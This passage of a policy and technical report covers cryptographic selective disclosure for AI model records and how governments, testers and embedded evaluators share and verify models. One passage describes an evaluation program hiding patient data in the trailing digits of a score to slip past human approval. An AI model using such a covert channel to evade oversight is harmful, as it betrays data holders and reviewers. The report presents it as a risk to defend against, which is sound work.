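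The company also has to prove that the hidden 38 is the number in the signed record. BBS makes this possible if the signer plans for it. BBS software normally hashes each field to turn it into a number, and the hashes of 38 and 39 don't show which is larger. Looker and colleagues say the signer should sign the number itself if it will be used in a range proof. A draft by Bormann (2026) describes how to attach such proofs to a BBS record through Pedersen commitments. These commitments can be added together, so the company could also prove that the total for several runs stayed below a limit without revealing the figure for any one of them.

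A zkVM is more flexible. *TrustBOM* (2026), a design for confidential lists of software components, notes that a zkVM can produce proofs from programs in ordinary programming languages. The company could write a program that checks the signature on an SD-JWT, recomputes the salted hash of field 3, and compares the number with the limit. This would work even if the signer had not planned for range proofs.

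A much simpler solution is for the company to add a field, "below 10²⁶ operations: yes", when it creates the record, and reveal that instead of the exact figure. This covers only the limits that the signer anticipated, but most legal thresholds are public.

### Choosing a method

| | SD-JWT | Merkle tree | BBS | Proof about a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent besides the visible facts | Signature, 8 hashes, 2 salts | Signature, 4 hashes, 2 salts | 464 bytes | Under 1 kB for a simple range proof, about 200 kB from a zkVM |
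| Can two agencies link their copies? | Yes, unless each gets a separate copy with new salts | Yes, unless each gets a separate copy with new salts | Only through the visible facts | Only through the visible facts, if the proof hides the signature |
| Ranges and sums | Only as ready-made fields | Only as ready-made fields | With additional proofs | Yes |
| Standard | IETF standard since November 2025 | Part of existing standards, including those for transparency logs | Draft | None widely adopted |
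| If quantum computers can break today's signatures | Safe with a newer signature algorithm | Safe with a newer signature algorithm | Attackers can forge records but can't read hidden fields | Depends on the proof system |

Looker and colleagues write that even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the fields hidden by a BBS proof, which matters for secrets that have to last for decades. But an agency that relies on the signature would eventually need a replacement. Their draft comes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart, and is meant to inform rather than to set a formal standard. By June 2026 it had reached its tenth revision but was still unpublished, according to IRTF records.

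SD-JWT is probably the best choice for the outbreak company. Its record is short, the weights already identify the model, and the company can use a ready-made field to answer the question about computation. A Merkle tree is better for long lists, such as the training records. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth extra work when the agency will ask questions that nobody can predict at signing.

### Prototypes for AI records

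Selective disclosure of AI model records is still at the proposal and prototype stage. *Trust in Software Supply Chains* (2023) proposed selective disclosure for software bills of materials, which list a program's components, and looked ahead to similar lists for AI. Its proposal relied on verifiable credentials, a format for signed claims that the holder can show to others. The web standards body W3C published version 2.0 of that format in May 2025. According to *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026), the specification for credentials based on SD-JWT was still a draft in July 2026.

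*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed bill of materials for AI, with software for creating one. It links a model to its data, code and settings so that a later change to any of them is detectable. The claims use the verifiable credentials format, but the main aim is to prevent tampering, and the format doesn't by itself hide any fields. UKRI's public grant record, *TAIBOM*, lists £740,263 of British government funding for the company leading the project.

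Researchers have gone further with ordinary software. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for questions like one a hospital might ask when researchers announce a serious flaw in a common component. The hospital needs to know whether its clinical system contains that component so it can decide whether to disconnect the system. The supplier may have reasons to hide the rest of the system's component list. The paper cites an experiment in which access to such lists helped attackers exploit flaws with a 77% success rate.

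The supplier commits to its list using a zero-knowledge set, the same tool that the Delft thesis on data provenance used for bank records. The hospital names the flaw and receives a proof that the affected component is or isn't in the list. For a list of 1,000 components, the commitment took about 0.27 seconds, each proof took less than 10 milliseconds, and checking a proof took less than half a millisecond. The design includes signing and a transparency log, but the prototype doesn't have them yet. The prototype also relies on an operator who sees the whole list.

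*VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a hidden list complies with a policy. Either approach could work for a model's datasets or licences, but a developer would first have to produce a reliable list of them.

### Who vouched for the hidden fields

Each of these methods proves that a field is in the signed record. If the company wrote and signed the record itself, the agency has only the company's word for the test score, and nobody outside the company has seen the hidden fields.

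A better record would combine signatures from those who know the facts. The health agency could sign the data sources, the cloud provider the computation and an independent laboratory the test score, with the hash of the weights in each signed statement. TechWorks' *What's in the box?*, a description of TAIBOM, similarly notes that a buyer might trust a claim less from the service provider than from a reputable test house. The training platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues is another possible source, because it writes the record during the run. Sorger and colleagues assume that suppliers write honest lists, so in their system a supplier that leaves out a component can get a valid proof that its product doesn't contain it.

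Even a hidden field that only the company has signed can be useful later. If a court orders the company to open field 6, the company can't replace what it wrote about known flaws with a more convenient answer.

### How narrow questions add up

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only the answer to one question, but the answers from several proofs can together reveal the secret. Suppose the agency knows that the company's figure for computation is between 0 and 127.

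| Question | Answer | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64? | Yes | 0–63 |
| Below 32? | No | 32–63 |
| Below 48? | Yes | 32–47 |
| Below 40? | Yes | 32–39 |
| Below 36? | No | 36–39 |
| Below 38? | No | 38–39 |
| Below 39? | Yes | 38 |

After seven perfectly secret proofs, the agency knows the exact number. In general, *k* yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to 2ᵏ values.

Averages can also reveal a single hospital's score. If the model's average score is 90% across 20 hospitals and 91% when one is left out, that hospital's score must be 20 × 90 − 19 × 91 = 71%.

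A single answer can reveal extra facts when combined with public information. Package directories show which components depend on which others, so a proof that a program contains one component also reveals that it contains that component's dependencies. Sorger and colleagues estimate that a "yes" reveals between 17 and 120 more components on average, depending on the programming language, while a "no" rules out only about one more. A model record has the same weakness. If the company confirms that it started from a particular public language model, the agency can look up that model's structure and whatever its developer has published about the data.

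The company can set a query budget, a limit on the number of questions it will answer. After the first three questions in the table, 16 values are still possible. But two agencies with budgets of three and four questions could work together to find the exact number. A fixed menu of questions is safer. If the company only ever confirms whether its figure is below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, asking again reveals nothing more.

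Adding random noise, as in differential privacy, works for statistics but is of little use for single facts. If each hospital's score can range from 0 to 100, changing one score can move the average of 20 hospitals by up to 5 points. At a privacy level of ε = 1, a standard method adds noise of about 5 points, enough to hide most differences between good and bad models. If the average instead covers 10,000 patients, one patient can move it by only 0.01 points, and the noise is negligible. For a single number, such as the amount of training computation, the noise would have to be as large as the whole range of possible values.

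Even with noise, the answers still need a budget, because an agency that asks the same question many times can average away the noise. The values of ε add up, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 use up a budget of 1. The company might also pick noise that makes its model look better, so the agency should help generate the random numbers, as it can for the training seed.

### Choosing only the favourable facts

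In the example, the agency sees a test score of 91% but not the field about small towns. Both facts it sees are true and correctly signed, yet they give a misleading picture. Because SD-JWT hides the names of withheld fields, the agency might not know that the record has a field for known flaws.

A reseller could cause the same problem without the company's knowledge. If the company reveals field 6 to a reseller, the reseller can remove it before passing the record on, and the signature will still be valid. Fett and colleagues describe an optional protection called key binding. The record specifies its holder's public key, and the holder uses the matching private key to sign the exact set of revealed fields, the intended recipient's name and a fresh random value. This stops others from removing revealed fields, but the holder can still choose which fields to reveal.

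The most direct remedy is to make some fields mandatory. In SD-JWT, the signer decides which fields are always visible, and the verifier can reject a record that lacks the ones it needs. The emergency agency should require the known flaws and the complete set of agreed test results, since a company that runs 20 tests could otherwise show only the best one. It should also specify what an acceptable answer contains, or the company could meet the requirement by writing "no significant flaws".

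Mandatory fields only cover dangers that someone anticipated. To ask about other dangers, the agency can choose its own questions after the company has committed to the record, as the hospital does in zkSBOM. But the more freedom the agency has to choose, the faster the answers can expose the company's secrets. A reasonable compromise is a few mandatory fields that every agency sees, plus a small number of questions that the agency can ask about anything.

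The company could also sign a flattering record for the emergency agency and a franker one for a regulator. Giving each agency a separate copy with new salts stops agencies from linking their records, but it also makes such differences harder to detect. Sorger and colleagues would have the supplier publish one commitment per product in a transparency log, so that every customer's proof refers to the same list. For a model that several agencies rely on, this consistency matters more than preventing the agencies from linking their records.

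There is no agreement yet on which fields should be mandatory in an AI bill of materials. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published 48 "minimum elements" but stated that they were not mandatory, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology. Some of these elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in quite differently. Several companies already sell software that creates AI bills of materials, but Friedman and Leiserson think practical use is at an early stage. Until there is a common minimum, the emergency agency will have to write its own list of required fields into the contract.

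## How agencies and companies share models in practice

Companies, government agencies and independent evaluators already give one another access to AI models, sometimes before public release. They rely on contracts, secrecy rules and promises. There is no public evidence that any of the main arrangements in the United States or Britain uses proofs of training, signed training records or attested hardware to establish what one side gave the other.

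### Companies and government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models for the US government. The order on "super intelligence" changed the unit's initials to CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) dates the order to September.

CAISI has agreements with five developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates those with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated these two to fit the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

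The models that developers give CAISI often have reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to break into a power station, testers can't tell whether it is able to, so they need a version that will answer. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. The companies get feedback they can use to improve their products.

NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether a company hands over the weights or lets CAISI query a model on the company's own servers, and it doesn't mention hashes, signatures or receipts. These details could matter in a dispute. Suppose criminals use a model in September to attack a hospital. CAISI says it tested the model in May and warned the developer, but the developer replies that CAISI tested a different version. Emails and ordinary logs might settle the matter, but each side controls its own.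 Memories are a poor substitute, particularly if the people involved change jobs, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials out of the unit.

The company could sign a hash of each version it submits, and CAISI could sign its findings and get a signed receipt for them. But a hash of the tested version may not identify the version the public uses. If the safeguards are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, the two versions can have the same weights and therefore the same hash. If the company trained the safeguards into the weights, the two hashes are unrelated, and CAISI would have only the company's word that one version came from the other. A proof of fine-tuning could show this, but the systems with published model sizes have proved only single training steps, on models with at most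 13 billion weights.

The public sees little of this work. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews. The unit's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders lose more when CAISI doesn't publish a report on an unreleased American model, because they can't test it themselves as they can GLM-5.2.

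The UK AI Security Institute has also relied on agreements with developers, because the British government set it up in 2023 without legal powers to demand access. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute non-public details of its safeguards and let it test with some protections switched off. The institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which makes it easier for others to repeat a test if they have the same model and questions.

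The two governments' testers published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and NIST lists a more recent joint project in its news. Testing by a second institute makes a mistake or a cover-up less likely, but if both institutes test the version the company supplies, neither can show that the company later released that version.

### The framework that companies remember but can't consult

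A second route for sharing models with the US government comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. It sets out a voluntary process:

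1. A developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

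The order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It also states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence or create any rights enforceable against the government. A developer whose model leaked from a government office therefore couldn't sue under the order, and would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government has classified the tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and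 that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". According to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), it is unclear who the trusted partners are and whether they can include foreign governments.

Even the companies that took part may be unable to prove what the framework requires. Officials shared a draft, companies sent back changes, and the White House then presented the result. Afterwards, the companies were "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The same article reports that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the briefings.

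If the administration wants to keep the framework's text secret, it could give each company a signed, salted hash of the final version. The hash wouldn't reveal the text, but if officials later produced a stricter version, the companies could show that it wasn't the one from August. Publishing the framework would be simpler and far more useful, because developers can't learn the rules from a hash.

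Several groups have asked the administration to publish its framework. In August, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter requested the standards the administration uses to restrict models. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote in a letter that the framework "must be public". The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for its release. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* lists what the group says is missing: how the framework operates, who participates, how the government selects companies, and what legal authority it relies on. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In early November, The Information reported that the administration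 was still refusing to release information about it.

Events in June make it hard to treat the process as purely voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the sequence. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank opposes the administration, but the dates support its main point, because OpenAI had already seen what could happen to a competitor when the government asked it to limit its release.

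Outsiders might never have learned why the launch was limited if OpenAI had not announced the request. If officials signed each request and approval, a company could later prove that it acted on the government's instructions, and Congress could check whether competitors got the same treatment. But an administration that values its freedom to act informally would have little reason to sign them.

### Sending a question to private data

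Under the testing agreements, a company has to let outsiders use its model. CAISI is also looking for ways to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test questions must stay secret. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for this purpose. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists intellectual property, data protection and national security as reasons for secrecy, and gives workplace productivity as an example of what researchers might measure.

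OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets researchers analyse information without seeing or copying it, as Collins (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, puts it. Suppose CAISI wants to know how well the outbreak model works on a hospital's admission notes. In the basic procedure, the question goes to the data:

1. The hospital keeps the real notes on its own server and publishes mock notes, which have the same format but invented contents.
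2. CAISI's researcher writes a program that runs the model and calculates a score, and tests it on the mock notes.
3. The researcher sends the program to the hospital with a request to run it on the real notes.
4. Someone at the hospital reads the program and approves or rejects it.
5. The server runs the approved program, and the hospital checks the result.
6. The researcher receives the result, for example "detected 91% of outbreaks".

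The approval step needs care, because a program can hide information in an innocent-looking answer. Suppose it returns 0.9100417. The score is 0.91, but the last digits could be the number of a patient with a particular illness. The hospital can prevent this by rounding every score to two decimal places. It also has to limit the number of queries.

This procedure protects the notes but not the model, which has to run on the hospital's server. The same steps can protect a private model if the company hosts it and approves the programs that query it, but then the company would see the notes. When both need protection, the two sides can use a trusted execution environment (TEE). Each side checks the attestation before sending its notes or model, and the program releases only the score. NIST hasn't announced which methods the project will use.

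PySyft's approval procedure gives the researcher no proof that the answer is right. The hospital could run the program on the mock notes, or leave out the difficult cases, and return the resulting score. In a stronger version, the hospital would publish a commitment to its notes before seeing the program. The program could then check the notes against the commitment inside the protected environment, and the chip would sign the score together with hashes of the notes, the program and the model. For now, the arrangement between CAISI and OpenMined is a contract to do research, and there is no promise of such proof in NIST's announcement.

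### Tests that developers can't study for

In August 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which takes a simpler approach in which NIST holds the test data. Models answer questions about data that their developers haven't seen. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes two ways to take part. Owners of private datasets can submit them with a task and learn how leading models perform. Developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with competitors. The first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

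Keeping the test data secret reduces the risk that a model learned the answers during training, but only if the data also stays secret during the test. If NIST sent images to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could keep them, so the strongest version of the test needs a copy of the model that runs under NIST's control.

Developers and data owners have to trust NIST to score everyone in the same way, and they must accept its rules to take part. To show that it hadn't changed the answers, NIST could publish a Merkle root of all the questions and correct answers before the first model arrives. After announcing the scores, it could reveal 50 of 1,000 questions, chosen at random, with their answers, so that developers could check their results on them. If NIST had used altered answers for 100 of the questions, the sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.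 NIST would have to replace the 50 revealed questions, because future models could train on them. There is no public sign that AITE makes such a commitment.

### From one agency to another

Federal agencies share access to AI models through USAi, a platform run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GSA says employees can use it to try leading models before their agency decides what to buy. In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to help agencies test those models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work covers test methods, guidelines for assessing models before deployment, and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA wants the methods to be clearer and more consistent across agencies.

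CAISI therefore gives GSA mostly expertise, not models. Neither announcement mentions a chain of custody or a signed link between a test result and a model version. Companies update their models often, so an agency could try one version in March, read a test report on another in May and buy a third in July. A useful report would include the vendor's signed hash of the version tested. Agencies that only query the model would also need a proof of which model answered, such as FlashProve's.

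Agencies can also share their own models with one another. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies operate, directs agencies to share AI code and models built for them. There are exceptions, such as when sharing would break the law or endanger security or privacy. The memorandum replaced one that was about a year old, so agencies should check for later changes before relying on it.

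M-25-21 encourages reuse, but it doesn't require agencies to sign each handover or keep a cryptographic chain of custody. For AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, it requires testing before use and a written impact assessment. Those documents help the agency that wrote them, but another agency that receives the model still needs to know whether its file is the one that was assessed.

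Suppose the emergency agency adapts the outbreak model and passes it to a transport agency. A minimal chain of custody could have four entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Statement | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We delivered model a41c | Company |
| 2 | We received model a41c | Emergency agency |
| 3 | We adapted a41c with our own records and delivered the result, 7be2 | Emergency agency |
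| 4 | We received model 7be2 | Transport agency |

The entries form a hash chain, as in a training record. If model 7be2 fails, the two agencies can test a stored copy of model a41c to see whether the complaint should go to the company. Without the chain, the transport agency might complain to the company about a model the company didn't make.

This requires only standard signatures, and agencies could require it today by choosing the non-repudiation control AU-10. The contract is more likely to be an obstacle than the technology. If the emergency agency bought a licence only for its own use of the model, it may not be allowed to pass on the weights.

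### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies also let private organisations examine their models and internal work. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the commitment "morally binding". Breaking it may embarrass a company, but an evaluator that suddenly lost access would need a contract it could enforce.

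Two companies have since described more specific arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

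OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What passes to the evaluator | Access similar to an employee's | Access within an agreed scope |
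| What the company can withhold from readers | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Control over publication | No veto | Can request a delay |
| Basis | Agreement between the two | Agreements with each assessor |

An evaluator working inside a company can learn things that no proof of training would show, such as whether staff ignored a warning. But outsiders have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as the company's openness. As far as is publicly known, neither company gives its evaluator cryptographic evidence, such as signed hashes of the documents and models it examined. If METR and Anthropic later disagreed about what METR had seen, each would have to produce its own records.

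### What a redaction hides from readers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, uses internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. METR put the pace at about twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

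That reason is plausible. Details of how AI sped up Anthropic's research could show competitors what to copy, and Anthropic might consider a faster race dangerous as well as bad for business. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and a reader without access to the evidence couldn't tell the difference.

Readers also can't judge how strongly the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose the visible evidence fits any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the redacted measurements narrow it to about 2. A reader could check the wide range but would have to take the figure of 2 on trust. Even a short redaction can remove most of the support for a number.

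METR told readers that the missing material was important, which a less independent evaluator might not have done. In a separate review that month, it also wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers therefore have some reason to trust METR's account of the hidden evidence, but only because of METR's conduct.

Selective disclosure could let readers check part of this. Before sending its draft to the company, METR could divide it into short passages, make a salted hash of each, and sign and timestamp the Merkle root. The published report would contain the visible passages with their salts, and only hashes for the rest. Readers could then confirm that the visible wording was METR's original and count the hidden passages. If METR had softened a sentence at the company's request, the new wording wouldn't match the original hash. METR would need a way to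 mark corrections, since companies review drafts partly to catch mistakes.

The hashes wouldn't show whether a redaction was justified. To check this, a second evaluator could read the hidden passages under the same secrecy rules, verify them against METR's signed root, and publish a short signed opinion on whether they support the conclusion and fit the company's stated reason for redacting them. The company could also agree to release the passages after a few years, when competitors would gain less from them, and the root would prevent anyone from rewriting them undetected in the meantime.

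A zero-knowledge proof could help show that a fixed calculation, such as an average of committed test results, was done correctly, but it can't prove that METR was right to regard one piece of evidence as more informative than another.

### What could strengthen each arrangement

Most of the improvements below need only hashes, signatures and someone willing to ask for them.

| Arrangement | Mechanism that could strengthen it | Obstacle to adoption |
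|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Signed hashes of the tested and released versions, and signed receipts for findings | Testers may not hold the weights, and safeguards trained into a model change its hash |
| June 2026 framework | Publication, or at least a signed hash of the final text, plus signed requests and approvals | The White House wants to keep the framework secret and has little reason to give up informal requests |
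| CAISI and OpenMined | Commitments to the data and model, with an attested program that releases only the score | Both sides have to trust the chip maker, and the agreement covers research, not a working service |
| AITE | A commitment to the test questions and answers, with a random sample opened after scoring | NIST has to replace every question it opens |
| USAi | Test reports tied to a signed model version, and spot checks of which model answered | Vendors update models often, and FlashProve can't yet handle ordinary commercial services |
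| Models passed between agencies | A signed chain of custody, required through AU-10 | M-25-21 doesn't ask for one, and licences may forbid passing on the weights |
| METR at Anthropic | A signed commitment to the full report before review, and a second evaluator to check redactions | Anthropic would have to show its most sensitive evidence to more outsiders |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | The same commitment, with a public timestamp that reveals how long publication took | OpenAI may not want outsiders to see how long it delayed a report |
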